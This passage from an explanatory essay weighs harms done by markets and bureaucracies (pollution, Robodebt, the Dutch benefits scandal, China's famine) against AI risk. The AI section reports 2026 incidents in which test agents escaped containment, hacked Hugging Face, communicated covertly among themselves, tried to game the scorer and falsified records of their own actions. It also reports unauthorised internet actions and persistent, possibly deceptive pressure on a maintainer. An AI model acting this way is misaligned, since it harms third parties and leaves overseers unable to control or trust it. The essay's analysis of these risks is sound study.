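An invented city with 100,000 deaths a year shows how researchers can get such different answers. One team counts only deaths from six diseases with well-established links to air pollution, 60,000 in all, and assumes that pollution raises the risk of dying from them by 20%. For every 100 of these deaths that would have happened anyway, pollution then adds 20, so it causes one in six of the 60,000, or 10,000. The team attributes 40% of the pollution to fossil fuels and the rest to wood stoves, farms and dust, so it blames fossil fuels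 for 4,000 deaths.

Another team counts every death except accidents, 90,000 in all, and assumes that dirty air raises the risk of death by 50%. Pollution then accounts for one death in three, or 30,000. The team attributes 60% of the pollution to fossil fuels, so it attributes 18,000 deaths to them. Neither team has miscounted. Real researchers disagree most about how much harm additional pollution does where the air is already very dirty, because few long-term studies have followed people there.

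Even the lowest estimate is a large number of early deaths. But fossil fuels also heat homes and power hospitals, and no country could have given them up in 1950 without great suffering. A fair comparison is with burning them more cleanly. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicted that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would produce about $2 trillion of benefits in 2020 at a cost of $65 billion. The EPA was assessing a law it administers, and most of the benefit depends on the dollar value it placed on avoiding an early death. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits thirtyfold, they would still exceed the costs.

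Like the factory on the river, a power station saves money by letting other people bear the damage, so correction has to come from outside the market, and sometimes it comes quickly. Smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act less than four years later. China's government acted without pressure from elections. After the American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings from its own monitor and the winter smog of 2013 caused public anger, the government restricted coal and closed polluting plants. Fine-particle pollution in China fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020. People in both countries could see the smog, but the lower levels of pollution that still kill many people in cleaner cities are invisible.

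### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who often owed nothing. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights in each period.

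Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing for the second half, when she claims benefits. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. To simplify the real rules, suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150. The table covers the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

| | What happened | After averaging |
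|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit due in total | $7,150 | $1,625 |
| Benefit paid | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |

She reported her income honestly and the tax records are correct, but averaging her income creates a debt of $5,525. It also understates her income for the months she worked, as if she had been entitled to $125 a fortnight then. She made no claim in those months, so nobody offsets that error against the debt. Averaging made errors in both directions, but the government pursued only the ones in its favour.

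Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that it suits people with steady earnings all year. He said students were especially likely to be caught out because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Recipients who disputed a debt had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the evidence, according to passages of the inquiry's report posted on Self-Employed Australia.

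Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, told Michael West Media that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the royal commission found the scheme had led to at least three known suicides.

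The department could lawfully have treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and obtained payslips before claiming a debt. This would have taken more staff time, but Robodebt did not save money. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, it has instead agreed to redress worth about A$2.4 billion. Most of that is cancelled or refunded debts that people never owed, and about A$587 million is compensation.

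The government faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept raising debts from income averaging alone until November 2019, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that month. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

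Robodebt's formula took no account of the people it harmed, but it survived partly because two officials deceived the people who were supposed to check it. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) explains that in 2017 one of them intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and that the other misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet.

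### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare fees, and parents pay the rest. For years, officials held that a parent who could not document her whole share was entitled to no benefit at all. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and the mother can document only €900 of her €1,000 share. She would have to repay the full €9,000 under this rule, but only €90 if officials reduced the benefit in proportion to the total costs she could document.

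The authority also treated many parents as fraudsters for small mistakes or for using an agency under suspicion. Its risk-scoring software used nationality as a factor, and the Dutch data protection regulator later fined the authority for discrimination. Some families lost their homes. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified for compensation as victims.

Unlike Robodebt, this was lawful as the courts then read the law. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict rule for years, until October 2019. Voters and politicians made matters worse at first. In 2013, television reports showed gangs bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits they weren't entitled to, and members of parliament demanded tougher action against fraud.

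One of the authority's own lawyers warned in March 2017 that it had wronged parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman criticised the authority that August. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament then forced the release of enough documents to bring about a parliamentary inquiry, which published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later.

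### Grain that existed only on paper

From 1959 to 1961, a famine in China killed between 15 million and 55 million people, and many historians estimate about 30 million. Mao Zedong had merged farms into huge communes and expected record harvests. Local officials earned praise for reporting such harvests and risked punishment for admitting failure.

The government based its share of the grain on the harvest that officials reported. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes and needs 60 to feed itself. If the state takes 30%, the village keeps 70 tonnes, which is enough. But if officials report a harvest of 200 tonnes, the state takes 60 and the village is left with 40, which is 20 tonnes less than it needs.

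China's leaders announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. The state collected nearly 40% of it, up from about a quarter two years earlier, though it sold some back. China also exported grain that year. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass starvation, and that areas that grew more food per person suffered more deaths.

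The government could therefore have taken less grain. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against doubters, which made officials still more afraid to report bad harvests. The government cut its grain collection and began importing large amounts of food only in 1961.

The famine supports Scott's warning about officials' simplified pictures, but it is a poor example of a system that no single person controls, because Mao held so much personal power. He made the mistake and punished the man who pointed it out, although bureaucracy made its effects far deadlier.

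### Fewer child deaths and less extreme poverty

Despite all this, people's lives have improved hugely. The death rate for children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). Even so, 4.9 million young children died in 2024, and WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) says cheap, proven treatments and good health care could have prevented most of these deaths.

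The death rate among young children fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5% a year since. If it had kept falling at the earlier pace, more than 900,000 fewer children would have died in 2024, assuming the same number of births. UNICEF also estimates that 27.3 million young children will die before 2030 if current trends continue, and that 8.2 million of them would live if every country met the United Nations target. As with the buses, the system has become much safer but still causes or permits many deaths that people know how to prevent.

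The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The bank counts people who live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* reports that the share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from about 60% in 1950 to 10% in 2025. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015. Few countries surveyed household incomes in the 1950s, so the early figures are rough estimates based partly on economic growth.

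Progress has since stopped. The share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), and 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, projects that the share will rise to around 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths. Of the 43 countries he identifies as not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10% by then, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. So in many of the worst places, people have too little working government.

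A broader United Nations measure, which includes schooling, housing and electricity, puts the number of poor people at 1.2 billion in 2026. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports a rise of 51.5 million in a year. The rise may be weak evidence about the past twelve months, because only 13 of the 108 countries had new data and population growth explains much of the increase.

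### Who deserves the credit

The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty largely to economic growth in East and South Asia. But Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, who study a longer period in *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty* (2023), conclude that extreme poverty was not normal before capitalism and spread as European powers drew other regions into a capitalist world economy. They compare wages with the cost of basic food and fuel, and examine heights and death rates, in five parts of the world since the sixteenth century. On their account, wages and heights fell, more people died early, and lasting improvement began only around the twentieth century, when socialist and anti-colonial movements were gaining strength.

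Critics dispute the bleak history as well as the explanation. In a 2019 reply to an earlier version of Hickel's argument, Joe Hasell and Max Roser pointed out that historical estimates of poverty do include food that families grow for themselves, and that other evidence, such as child deaths, shows how hard life was before industrialisation. The wage figures mostly describe day labourers, but many people in the past were farmers who seldom worked for wages. The word "capitalism" is also a problem, because a colonial army that seizes land is using force, which an economist who favours free markets could condemn as strongly as Hickel does.

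Estimates of how poverty changed during China's market reforms depend on how it is measured. By the World Bank's figures, most Chinese people were extremely poor in the early 1980s, and poverty then fell quickly as the reforms took hold. Sullivan, Hickel and Michail Moatsos (2023) instead measured whether people could afford a basic basket of food, fuel, clothing and housing. They found that on average only 5.6% of people could not afford it during the 1980s. That share rose to 68% in the mid-1990s, after the government lifted price controls, and then fell.

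Both could be right about their own measure. A worker might earn 100 yuan when the basket costs 80, and ten years later earn 200 when it costs 250, so he can no longer afford it. But general prices may have risen by only 80%, because televisions and bicycles became cheaper, and by that index he is better off. The 5.6% figure has a problem too, because China rationed food in the early 1980s, and a low official price doesn't help someone who isn't allowed to buy more.

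The case for the state is stronger on health. Life expectancy in China rose from at most about 40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, despite the famine and before most of the market reforms, as the government trained village health workers and vaccinated children. Incomes, which rose enormously after 1980, are better evidence for markets.

Often nobody can divide the credit for a good result between markets and bureaucracies. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated with a model that vaccines account for 40% of the fall in infant deaths worldwide since 1974. Companies make most vaccines, and governments and charities buy them and pay nurses to give them. If a vaccine saves 100 children, all 100 would die without either the manufacturer or the clinic, so each could be credited with saving all of them.

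Neither explanation for these improvements fits well with the idea that people have already lost control to existing systems. If growth was the main cause, a market with no concern for the poor made many of them much better off. If social movements were the main cause, people had enough power to make institutions treat them better.

### Sen on famine and democracy

The best-known evidence that people's power over a government can save lives comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He attributed this to a free press, which tells a government early that people are starving, and to elections, which give it a reason to care.

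India is his main example. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed 2 to 3 million people, and censorship helped conceal it. India has had no famine on that scale since it became independent in 1947, though its harvests have sometimes failed. During a severe drought in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government hired up to 5 million people for public works so that they could buy food. China grew more food per person than India in the late 1950s, but its newspapers printed the false harvest figures and no opposition party could demand a change of policy.

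Sen's claim is a correlation, and famines are rare. Most democracies have been fairly rich, and rich countries seldom have famines under any government. Critics also propose exceptions, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. All three killed far fewer people than the Chinese famine, and whether they count as exceptions depends on how many deaths make a famine.

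Sen did not think that democracy prevents all hunger. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had nearly 4 million more deaths in an ordinary year than it would have had at China's death rate. Over eight years, that is more deaths than a middle estimate for the Chinese famine. These deaths were spread across the country and happened every year, so they were not news and no government fell because of them. Voters and newspapers were much better at preventing sudden starvation than a steady lack of food and clinics.

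### How long correction took

For each harm, the table gives a date when people in authority had a clear warning and a date when they made a major correction.

| Case | Warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950, cancer studies | 2003, international treaty | 53 years |
| PFOA at DuPont | 1984, executives' meeting | 2013, company stops using it | 29 years |
| London smog | 1952, mass deaths | 1956, Clean Air Act | 4 years |
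| Robodebt | 2016, public criticism | 2019, court ruling | 3 years |
| Dutch benefits | 2017, ombudsman's report | 2019, court drops the strict rule | 2 years |
| Chinese famine | 1959, Peng's criticism | 1961, smaller grain collections | 2 years |

The starting dates are debatable. For example, Australian officials had legal advice against averaging in 2014, and counting from then would make the Robodebt delay five years. The cases are also famous, mostly because somebody eventually exposed them, so the table can't include harms that nobody has exposed.

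The Chinese famine has one of the shortest delays before correction, but by far the most deaths from a single policy. Two years is quick for correcting a billing error but far too slow when people are running out of food, so the speed of correction has to be judged against how fast the harm grows.

Harm was usually corrected only when somebody outside the organisation found out what was happening and could overrule the organisation. The cattle farmers did this for PFOA through their lawsuit, as journalists and members of parliament did in the Netherlands. The Australian Ombudsman rightly suspected a problem but could not force the department to stop, so the debts continued until the case reached a court. In China, the people who knew about the famine could not safely say so.

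There is good evidence that existing systems fail people, in the sense that markets and bureaucracies can go on doing serious, avoidable harm for years after somebody has warned about it. The stronger claims, that people would on the whole be better off without these systems or can no longer change them, are poorly supported. People have changed them many times, though often only after decades, and more easily when the victims could vote, sue or get newspaper coverage.

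## How much of the danger from AI is still speculative

Anyone who doubts the harm done by markets and bureaucracies can check court rulings and death statistics. Nobody can do that for a superintelligence, because nobody has built one, and so critics call the danger speculative. But the catastrophe that rationalists fear would take several steps, and by late 2026 researchers could measure some of them:

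1. AI systems can carry out long tasks alone.
2. They sometimes act outside their instructions.
3. They speed up the research that produces better AI.
4. They escape human correction for good.
5. They then cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

(Gradual disempowerment would take a different route.)

Evidence about the early steps matters even if nobody can test the later ones. Suppose that in 2023 a woman gave each of the first three steps a 50% chance. She thought that if all three happened, there was a 10% chance of an escape, and that half of all escapes would end in catastrophe. Her estimate of the whole risk was

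0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6%

If she then learns that the first three are true, her estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. That is eight times her earlier estimate, but she has learned nothing about escapes, and her 10% may still be a bad guess.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long people need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though it does not necessarily run for 12 hours itself.

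METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simplified version, a model's odds of success are 12 hours divided by the length of the task:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 38 minutes | 95% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

So a model that can sometimes do more than a day's work may be dependable only for short jobs.

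AI has progressed faster than even the people who measure it expected. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would take to do them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

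The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth look less impressive and the later growth more impressive.

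In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Developers can reward a model for correct code or mathematics millions of times because a computer can check the answer, but it can't quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that the measures showing faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

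Results from real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest lengths more than thirty times as long. This is partly because METR bases its task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster.

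Naam's figures are a strong reason not to expect AI to run a company's research alone yet. They are less reassuring about harm, because someone breaking into computers can keep trying. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several of the company's models could hack. OpenAI had tried to cut the models off from the internet, but they got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and was running with reduced safeguards.

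Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records during six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant each agent (a running copy of a model) to work separately, but about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like a real solution. The scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not raise their scores.

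The agents' written reasoning shows that they often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" but continued in order to reach the goal. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined because they expected the group's research to be useful, and that they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is relevant to the old LessWrong dispute about whether copies of one mind would cooperate. These agents cooperated well enough to break into a company, though they also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests.

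At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but people rely on the same records.

The investigation mainly covered one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

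### Incidents elsewhere

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in August that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its hacking tests, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The test involved seven models, so the overall rate of 8% doesn't reliably show how a typical model behaves.

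Scientific American points out that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried persistently, and perhaps deceptively, to get a software maintainer to accept its code. He refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If a model believes it is in a simulation, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knows are real.

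Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Wiener used the same image in the 1950s.

In a newer case, a security researcher's AI tool left its test environment on 25 October and began taking records of real customers from WorkOS, an American software company, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). An employee noticed five days later, after the tool had finished. The researcher said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data.

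### Runaway agents or careless firms

People worried about superintelligence see these incidents as examples of systems pursuing a goal past the limits their makers set. Nobody told the agents in July to attack Hugging Face. They sought information and access because these seemed useful for a different task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Shalizi may be right that language models have no goals of their own, but hundreds of them still carried out an attack over several days.

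Institutional critics can answer that companies ran dangerous tests badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An agent left the first unauthorised message in May, and later that month one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In July, other staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but did not know what the messages meant. They accidentally deleted the agents' message board and restarted the tests, and within days the agents built another. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* describes cases in which testers told models they were in a simulation, but set-up mistakes left a route to the internet open.

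The evidence of carelessness is good, but the evidence that competition caused it is weaker. Agents also misbehaved in a test by AISI, which sells nothing and has no rivals. Competition may still have shaped the models AISI tested, since companies built them.

The security and alignment explanations of the attack are mostly compatible, because it needed both an opening and agents inclined to use it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security. OpenAI also found that a training run behind its research model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. The training optimised the model for a score, and a company chose what to score.

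These explanations conflict only if one is taken to be complete. If bad configuration were the only cause, careful testing should end the incidents. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested these allegations.

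Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That total can't settle how much of the danger is still speculative, because companies that search harder will also find more incidents. A better test would compare the number of serious incidents per thousand runs before and after companies improved their controls.

### AI that speeds up AI research

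METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain.

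Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

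Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if the figure were right for some work, the company could be going only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 45 + 55 ÷ 12, or about 50 days. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 45 days. To go much faster, the company would need AI to take over the remaining work, and if that work is mostly judgement, METR's November results suggest that models are not ready to do it.

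A speed-up also does not necessarily lead to further speed-ups. A company that works at twice its old pace for three years makes six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it works at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it makes 14 years' worth. A single estimate from October 2026 is consistent with both a constant speed-up and a growing one.

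In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The company says people are still central to its research. The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is fairly good, but nobody has shown that it sustains itself.

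Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already reached it, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

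### Escape and what might follow

No AI is known to have escaped human correction for good. To do that, an AI would need computers that nobody could find or switch off, a lasting supply of power, and the ability to outlast the people looking for it. The agents in July had none of these. Their attack had faded by 13 July, partly because many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, had simply ended.

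OpenAI did not notice the agents until 19 July, so it can't take credit for stopping the attack on Hugging Face. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity had gone on for days. In the September case, California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. These delays were much shorter than the three years it took to stop Robodebt, but the agents also worked far faster than a welfare department.

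Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

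Even a lasting botnet would be very far from human extinction. The claim that a superintelligence would cause extinction rests on arguments about its goals, its abilities and how long it would need people, and no experiment has tested those arguments together. This part of the case can fairly be called speculative, though the claim that AI agents act outside their instructions no longer can.

### What forecasts can add

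Surveys of experts cannot replace the missing evidence, and most of them cover when powerful AI will arrive, not what it will do. Their results are also easy to misread. Suppose the median expert gives an 80% chance that an AI able to outperform most professionals at every kind of desk work will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at 40%, not 50%.

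The best-known survey about the danger itself dates from late 2023, when Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts questioned more than 2,700 AI researchers. They asked some participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The wording of the questions evidently affected the answers.

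The guests at Schumer's forum gave estimates of the risk between 0 and 90%. The midpoint, 45%, depends on whom he invited. A wide spread doesn't justify settling on zero either. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 20%, someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 10%. She would need a good reason to dismiss the second forecaster to get close to zero.

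A lack of precedent doesn't settle whether a danger is real either. No single bomb had destroyed a city before 1945. But before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists rejected the idea because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has as good a reason to expect superintelligence to be safe.

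The incidents so far offer only a weak kind of reassurance. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and none of these cases is known to have become permanent. Suppose each of 80 incidents had the same independent chance, p, of becoming permanent. The chance that none did is

(1 − p)⁸⁰

which is still 5% when p is 3.7%. The record therefore counts strongly against a chance much higher than that, but it cannot distinguish 1% from zero. If p really were 3.7%, another 80 incidents would bring at least one permanent escape with 95% probability. Even this assumes that later agents are no better at escaping than those of 2026.

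## What each view implies for priorities

A foundation with $50 million to give away this year has to choose before anyone knows whether the chance of a permanent AI escape is 1% or zero. It could pay lawyers to help people challenge automated decisions like Robodebt's, or researchers to work on alignment. The experiments with headlines suggest that reading about one danger may not make people care less about the other, but money given to one cause can't also go to the other.

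### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, usually compare problems in three ways. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how little other people already spend on it (neglectedness) and how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability). Multiplying the three gives the value of a grant:

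good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

For the units to cancel, scale has to mean the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% rise in spending would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises spending.

Suppose two problems are equally large and tractable, but people spend $1 billion a year on the first and $10 million on the second. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.1% and on the second by 10%, so it does a hundred times as much good when spent on the second. Likewise, having forty inspectors already at the chemical plant was a reason to send the next one to the dam.

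The two sides disagree about all three answers, including scale. Tobacco alone kills more than 7 million people a year. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion, but it may never happen. A 1% chance of extinction gives an expected toll of 82 million, or about twelve years of tobacco deaths, and a 10% chance gives more than a century of them. Anyone who counts only people alive today therefore has to estimate the probability of extinction before saying which problem is bigger.

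How neglected a problem is depends on how one defines it. Courts, unions, regulators and political parties all work on the behaviour of markets and bureaucracies, so it must be one of the least neglected problems in the world. But perhaps nobody is checking a narrower problem, such as how one region's benefits software treats people who look after a sick parent. It is also unclear whether to count the many safety researchers at AI companies as working on existential risk, since work that makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it easier to sell.

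Existing systems are the more tractable problem, because people have corrected them before. Smoking among American adults fell by about three quarters, and a court stopped Robodebt. People have no such record with superintelligence. Rationalists answer that the work has to be done before a superintelligence exists, because people may get no second attempt. Sceptics used to reply that nobody can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist. The incidents of 2026 weakened that reply, because researchers can now study real agents that ignored their limits, although a method that controls those agents might fail on a much more capable one.

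The test compares uses of the next dollar. It doesn't imply that a whole society should put everything into one problem, because a problem stops being neglected once it receives that much money. The test also leaves out duties, such as Detroit's duty to compensate Robert Williams, which doesn't depend on how his case scores.

### A break-even sum

Suppose the foundation's $50 million would certainly save 10,000 lives if it went to tobacco control. Spent on AI safety, it would lower the chance of extinction by some amount r. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the two grants are equally good when

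r × 8.2 billion = 10,000

which makes r about 0.0000012, or 1.2 in a million. That sounds easy to beat, but how easy depends on the size of the risk.

| Chance of extinction without the grant | Share of that risk the grant must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 82,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 8,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 820 |
| 1 in a million | More than all of it |

Nobody can measure r, because observing a change that small would take millions of Earths, half of them with the grant and half without. Researchers can measure more immediate effects, such as whether new monitoring software catches more agents that exceed their instructions, but they have to guess how this changes the chance of extinction. An optimist who guesses that r is 10 in a million values the grant at 82,000 lives. A pessimist who guesses 0.1 in a million values it at 820. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but their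 different guesses lead them to disagree about where the money should go.

Counting future people lowers the threshold. If 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, the grant breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 1 in 11 million. Bostrom has argued that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion future lives, which lowers the threshold to 1 in a trillion. Philosophers who think never being born wrongs nobody would keep the threshold at 1.2 in a million.

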